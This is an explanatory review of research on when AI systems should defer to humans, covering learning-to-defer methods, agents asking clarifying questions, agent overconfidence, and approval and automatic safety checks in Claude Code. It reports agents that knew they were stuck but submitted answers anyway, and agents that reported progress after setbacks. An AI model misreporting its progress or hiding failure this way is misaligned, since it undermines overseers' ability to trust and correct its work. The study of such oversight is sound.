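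The tired analyst is a hard case for these conditions. A recovery that affects only the analyst changes a private state, and may not show up in the outcomes or in a colleague's work. If the fitted dynamics pull private states back towards their usual level, the system's estimate for an unconsulted expert will drift back too, and may eventually prompt another consultation. This works only if people in the archive recovered at a pace similar to the analyst's. The system doesn't refit its equations after deployment, so it can't learn a new pattern of recovery from later results.

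The tests used three real datasets, named after Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, and eight bandit methods for choosing whom to consult. Some methods favour uncertain options, some choose partly at random, and others discount old results or check for sudden changes. All used the same archive and the same kind of internal forecaster. The table shows the average sum of squared error and fees.

| Method | Delhi | Jena | Melbourne |
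|---|---|---|---|
| Switching state-space model | 0.954 | 2.502 | 2.321 |
| Best of the eight bandit methods | 0.966 | 2.768 | 2.360 |
| Worst of the eight bandit methods | 1.127 | 3.030 | 2.473 |

The new method had the lowest cost on all three datasets, by 9.6% in Jena but by less than 2% in the other two. In Delhi, where each consultation had a fee of 0.22, it consulted an expert in only 8 of 472 rounds. In Jena and the third dataset, consultation was free and the method consulted an expert in every round, so its advantage there came from picking better experts. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee in Jena, consultation fell from 100% of rounds to 61% at a fee of 0.8 and to zero at 6.4. The method had the lowest cost at every fee they tried except the highest, where it tied with the best alternatives.

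They also kept the same fitted model but replaced the lowest-cost rule with one that sometimes explores. The cost in Jena rose from 2.502 to 2.766, about the same as the best bandit method's. Exploration therefore did more harm than good once the model could infer enough without it. Updating beliefs about absent experts mattered much less. When experts left and came back, the cost in Jena was 2.906 with this updating and 2.915 when the system started afresh with each returning expert.

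The four experts in each dataset were ridge-regression forecasters, simple statistical programs trained on the early part of the data, so the results don't show how well the method tracks human experts. Programs also make the archive easy to build, because each can forecast every past date. The bank has no such archive for its analysts, because usually only one analyst has reviewed each application.

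## When should a human take over during a task of many steps?

An application for a bank account needs only one decision, and a mistake on it doesn't affect the next application. Other tasks take many steps, each of which affects later ones. For example, when a customer reports that a stranger has taken money from their account, the bank has to interview the customer, trace the money, freeze the right accounts and decide on a refund. If an AI agent, a program that carries out steps on its own, freezes the wrong account, the thief may move the money before anyone notices, and no analyst can recover it after that.

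A late handover may leave the analyst with fewer options and force them to work from somebody else's notes. If the handover comes too early, the analyst spends time reviewing steps the agent could have handled. Each transfer also takes time, because whoever takes over must first find out what has happened.

### A two-step example

Suppose the task has only two steps, the interview and the refund decision, and the case ends well only if both are done correctly. The model conducts 95% of interviews correctly and an analyst 93%. The model decides 60% of refunds correctly. An analyst decides 90% correctly after speaking to the customer, but 70% with only the model's notes. Each step an analyst takes costs 5% of the value of a correctly handled case.

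| Interview | Refund decision | Handled correctly | After the cost of analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57.0% | 0.570 |
| Model | Analyst | 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% | 0.615 |
| Analyst | Model | 0.93 × 0.60 = 55.8% | 0.508 |
| Analyst | Analyst | 0.93 × 0.90 = 83.7% | 0.737 |

An L2D system that looks at one step at a time leaves the interview to the model, because the model's 0.95 is higher than the analyst's 0.93, and defers only the refund decision. It handles 66.5% of cases correctly. Handing the case to the analyst at the start raises this to 83.7%, even though the model's high confidence on the interview is justified. Better calibration wouldn't help, since every probability here is already correct. The system makes the wrong choice because it doesn't account for what the analyst learns from the interview.

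The best time to hand over depends on how much accuracy an analyst loses by taking over late. If better notes raised the late analyst's accuracy from 70% to 83%, letting the model do the interview would be slightly better than handing over at the start.

### Sequential learning to defer

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022; first posted in 2021) extended L2D to tasks of many steps. Its setting is a hospital with a fixed treatment model and records of what its clinicians did and how patients fared. The system can't experiment on patients, so it has to learn from the records when to defer.

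The system first estimates the dynamics, or how each action tends to change a patient's condition. Because the dynamics may change over time, it makes a separate estimate for each time step. Suppose 20 patients in the same condition received the same drug at step 10, and 14 improved. If the system starts by treating improvement and no improvement as equally likely, it estimates the chance of improvement at about 0.68, but anything from about 0.5 to 0.85 is plausible. It therefore draws many plausible versions of the dynamics instead of relying on one.

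The system then works backwards from the last step. For every condition a patient might be in, it compares two futures:

- the model acts now, and later steps follow the deferral policy, or
- the expert acts now, and later steps follow the deferral policy.

Deferring later remains possible in both, so the comparison is between deferring now and waiting at least one more step. With V for the expected total reward, c for the cost of deferring and τ for a threshold, the system defers when

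P( V(model now) < V(expert now) − c ) > τ

The probability is the share of plausible versions in which deferring now is the better choice. If that is true in 80 of 100 versions, the system defers when τ is 0.5 but not when τ is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues suggest a lower c for critical care than for chronic illness, so that the system defers more readily in critical care.

The records limit how accurate the estimates can be. If clinicians never used the drug the model recommends at some stage, the data contain nothing about its effects there, and the estimate comes entirely from the starting assumptions. Estimating each step separately also leaves fewer records for each estimate.

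When the system defers, it can also tell the clinician what kind of uncertainty lies behind the decision. It splits the variance of the final outcome into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each version + variance of the average outcome across versions

The variance within versions is aleatoric, and the variance across versions is epistemic. Suppose half the versions predict an average outcome of 60 and half predict 80, and individual outcomes have a variance of 400 within each version. The predicted averages have a variance of 100, so the total variance is 500 and a fifth of it is epistemic. When the epistemic share is large, collecting more data or consulting several experts may help. When the aleatoric share is large, the patient's course is hard to predict even with a good model.

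In Joshi and colleagues' two examples, one from artificial data and one from a diabetes simulator, the epistemic share was only about 1%. This may be an underestimate, because the calculation fixes some parameters at a single estimate.

### The early tests

The artificial task had 15 steps and eight states. One state had a reward of −5 and the rest had +1. The model made its mistakes before the bad state, in states where the reward was still +1 but its actions made the bad state more likely. The harmful action also changed partway through the task. With no penalty for deferring, the full method handed over to the human in these earlier states. A version that considered only the next reward waited until the bad state.

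The diabetes test used a simulator in which one patient's characteristics gradually changed into another's over 24 hours. The HIV tests used the records of 32,960 patients. The table shows average total reward, with the share of deferred steps in brackets. The rewards exclude the penalty for deferring.

| Policy | Artificial task | Diabetes simulator | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
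| Model alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Expert alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's L2D | 6.37 (47%) | −15.16 (1%) | 3.82 (29%) | 4.73 (42%) |
| Sequential, next reward only | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
| Sequential, dynamics assumed constant | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
| Sequential, full method | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |

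The full method had the highest reward in every column. In the diabetes simulator, however, its lead over the version that used only the next reward was within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to how quickly treatment effects appear in that simulator. In the first HIV study, the full method did about as well as the expert while deferring on only a third of the steps. Using one version of the dynamics instead of many lowered its reward in that study from 14.79 to 9.31.

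No clinician took over in any of these tests. The diabetes "expert" was another learned policy, and in the HIV studies deferring meant switching to a different drug therapy. The method also assumes that an expert who takes over late will act as experts in the records did with patients in the same condition, and will lose no time catching up.

### A price for every transfer

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, charge for the handover itself as well as for the human's time. In their set-up, control can pass back and forth, as in a partly automated car. The total cost adds up three things at every step:

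cost of what happens + cost of whoever has control + cost of switching, if control has just changed

Suppose that having a human drive in heavy traffic reduces loss by 2 units per step, after accounting for the driver's effort, and that each switch adds 1.5 units. For a single busy step, taking over and handing back adds 3 units and saves only 2, so the machine should keep control. If three busy steps come in a row, the human saves 6 units for the same two switches and should take over. The best choice also depends on who is already driving. If the human has control and one quiet step separates two busy stretches, switching to the machine and back may not be worthwhile.

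In the first layer of the process, the switching policy chooses who acts, based on the situation and on who acted last, and that driver picks an action in their usual way. In the second layer, the surroundings respond to the action. This separation lets the system estimate each driver's habits apart from the behaviour of traffic, which is the same for every driver.

The probabilities are unknown at first, so the system keeps a range of plausible values for each one and plans as if the most favourable values were true. It therefore tries a driver it has rarely used if that driver might be excellent, and the results narrow the range. This lets the system explore without choosing drivers at random.

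Regret here is the extra cost compared with the best switching policy for drivers and traffic whose behaviour is already known. Let T be the total number of steps, L the number of steps in each trip, and S, A and D the numbers of situations, actions and drivers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most about

L · √(A · S · D · T) + L · S · √(A · T)

The first term is the regret from learning how the drivers behave, and the second is the regret from learning how the traffic responds. Both grow like √T, slower than the T^(2/3) rate for bandits with switching costs, because drivers and traffic here follow fixed probabilities instead of a worst-case sequence.

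For one team of drivers, the bound is no better than a standard learning algorithm's. The benefit comes from sharing what the system learns about traffic among teams. With ten teams on similar roads, the traffic term is about 3.2 times as large as for one team, rather than ten times.

The tests simulated trips of ten steps on a three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine had trained on empty roads, and the simulated human judged obstacles imperfectly but coped better with traffic. The system learned to let the machine drive on quiet roads and bring in the human on busy ones. It did about as well as the standard algorithm with one team and clearly better with ten teams.

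Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that people act the same way whether or not control has just changed, and acknowledge that this is often untrue. In their process, a new driver also acts immediately. If a real driver needs two steps to assess the road, the handover has to begin two steps before the heavy traffic, while the machine is still driving well. This is another case where the model should defer before its confidence drops.

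### When the agent doesn't know what the user wants

Agents built on language models now do office work and software development in runs of dozens or hundreds of actions. An agent can stop at any point to ask a person, either because it doesn't know what the user wants or because it doubts that it can do the job. If the user hasn't said whether "last quarter" means the calendar or the financial quarter, even a more capable model can't know, but the user can settle it in a few words. When the agent doubts its ability, someone should check the work or take it over.

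An agent that asks what the user wants usually stays in charge of the task, but Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, note that asking interrupts the person, delays the work until they answer, and wears down their trust if it happens too often. The researchers removed information from well-specified tasks and gave agents a simulated user to ask. The missing information was either the goal, a constraint such as a spending limit, an input such as the right file, or background context.

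On 100 tasks that required various software tools, the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rose by 32 percentage points when the models could ask questions. But GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt, and Sonnet asked about 0.8. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet about how busy the user was. Across 300 attempts, it asked 124 questions when the user was a busy executive, 186 when the instructions didn't mention the user's time, and 266 when the user was waiting to help. Being able to ask raised the share of completed subgoals by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points respectively, so the 80 extra questions in the last case added only 2.3 points. A user who can estimate the value of their own time could set the deferral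 rate by telling the model how busy they are.

Agents do much worse when they have to discover that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 300 tasks with three to five gaps each, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two conflicting instructions. A simulated colleague answered a question only if it was about one of the gaps. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

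| Model | Database queries, all information given | Database queries, agent must ask | Software, all information given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The drop looks so steep partly because a task fails if even one gap remains, which means an agent can ask most of the right questions and still fail most of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the measured 39.3%.

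A model that notices a gap doesn't always ask for help. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures for Claude, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Training can improve this behaviour. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks.

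### Early and late answers

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses value. They removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two kinds of missing information and two sets of tasks.

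| When the answer arrived | Goal, tool use | Input, tool use | Goal, software repair | Input, software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| After 10% of the run | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

In the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal helped almost as much after 10% of the run as at the start, but by 70% it didn't help at all. An agent that has misunderstood the goal works toward the wrong thing with every action. A missing input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by exploring, so an answer about the input still helped a little at the halfway point.

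In software repair, even answers that arrived after 90% of the run beat no answer, which contradicts the abstract's conclusion that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Late corrections may still have helped because code is easy to rewrite. Each figure comes from only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows mean little.

If an agent asked all its questions before starting, it would get answers about the goal in time, but it can't find all the gaps that early. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the request but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A sensible compromise is for the agent to explore first, ask about the goal before changing anything, and ask about inputs when it finds they are missing.

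Gulati and colleagues also recorded when agents asked questions without being prompted, in 100 sessions of simulated office work per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider this timing too late for questions about goals. But in their tests on office tasks, even early answers about the goal did not improve results, so asking sooner might not have helped.

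### When the agent doubts its own ability

An agent could hand a task over to a human when it estimates a low chance of success, just as a classifier in rejection learning defers when its confidence is low. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 software-repair tasks. A second copy of the same model inspected the work at several points and estimated the chance of success. The table shows the average estimates as percentages.

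| Model | Actual success | Estimate after 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% | On the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

Confidence fell during the run and was high again for the finished work. Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other, so the fall was little help in predicting which runs would fail. The AUC for telling successes from failures was between 0.49 and 0.64 during the run, where guessing gives 0.50. A policy that called a person whenever confidence dropped would interrupt successful runs almost as often as failing ones.

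Recalibration reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's ECE on finished work from 0.42 to 0.01 but left the order of the runs unchanged. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, neither AUC gain was statistically significant.

Newer models did better on a different kind of task. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks. At some steps, the simulator made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by making the agent drop an object. The agents repeatedly reported what they had achieved, whether the last step had helped, and whether they expected to finish.

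Forecasts of the final outcome made during the run had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81, compared with 0.63 to 0.93 for judgements of current progress and 0.53 to 0.83 for judgements of the latest step's effect. Recalibration again brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. The tasks ranged from waving a hand to chores with several goals. This variety makes it easier to rank likely successes above likely failures, so the higher figures don't prove that newer models assess their own performance more accurately.

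The agents were worst at noticing setbacks. In one run, an agent dropped the bread it was supposed to eat, saw that its hand was empty and reported progress with 88% confidence, while the bread lay in view on the floor. Late in the runs, the models overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found that a false report of progress tended to raise confidence in the final outcome. An agent can therefore become less likely to call for help just after something has gone wrong.

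A bank could use such confidence to choose which steps a person should check, but it would need to test its own agent separately, because the signal ranged from good to nearly useless depending on the model. Neither study handed work to a person, so they measure whether an agent recognises trouble but not whether a person who took over at that point could still fix the problem.

### Approving each action

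Developers often have users approve each of an agent's actions rather than let the agent decide when to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked before running commands or changing files. Users clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention.

Many users relax this arrangement as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic report from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. The report, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets the trend as a gradual build-up of trust, but cautions that some users may be changing a default they never liked. People who trust the agent from the start may be more likely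 to keep using it, which would produce the same trend even if no one's trust grew.

Experienced users also interrupt more. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites the report's figures of about 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing it, while someone who has switched off approvals has to step in after the agent starts. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These figures don't measure how many of the questions were necessary.

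Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, since most commands are safe. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

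An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published this comparison when it was about to make that check the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so people at work might be more careful. The decline within sessions is still a reason for caution about any policy that sends people a long series of nearly identical cases.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. A plan usually comes before the agent has done much work, when an answer about the goal is most useful, and the user knows the goal better than the agent does. Judging a single command in the middle of a long run often requires technical judgement and knowledge of everything that came before. An analyst overseeing a bank's agent would probably make better use of their time by approving the plan for an investigation than by approving every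 database search.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the program returns to manual approval. This handover comes only after the agent has repeatedly run into trouble, and the user may not have been following the session. They would be less tired of approval requests than the testers who had already seen fifty, but would also know less about what the agent had been doing. Anthropic gives no figures for how well people judge commands after such a handover. It recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
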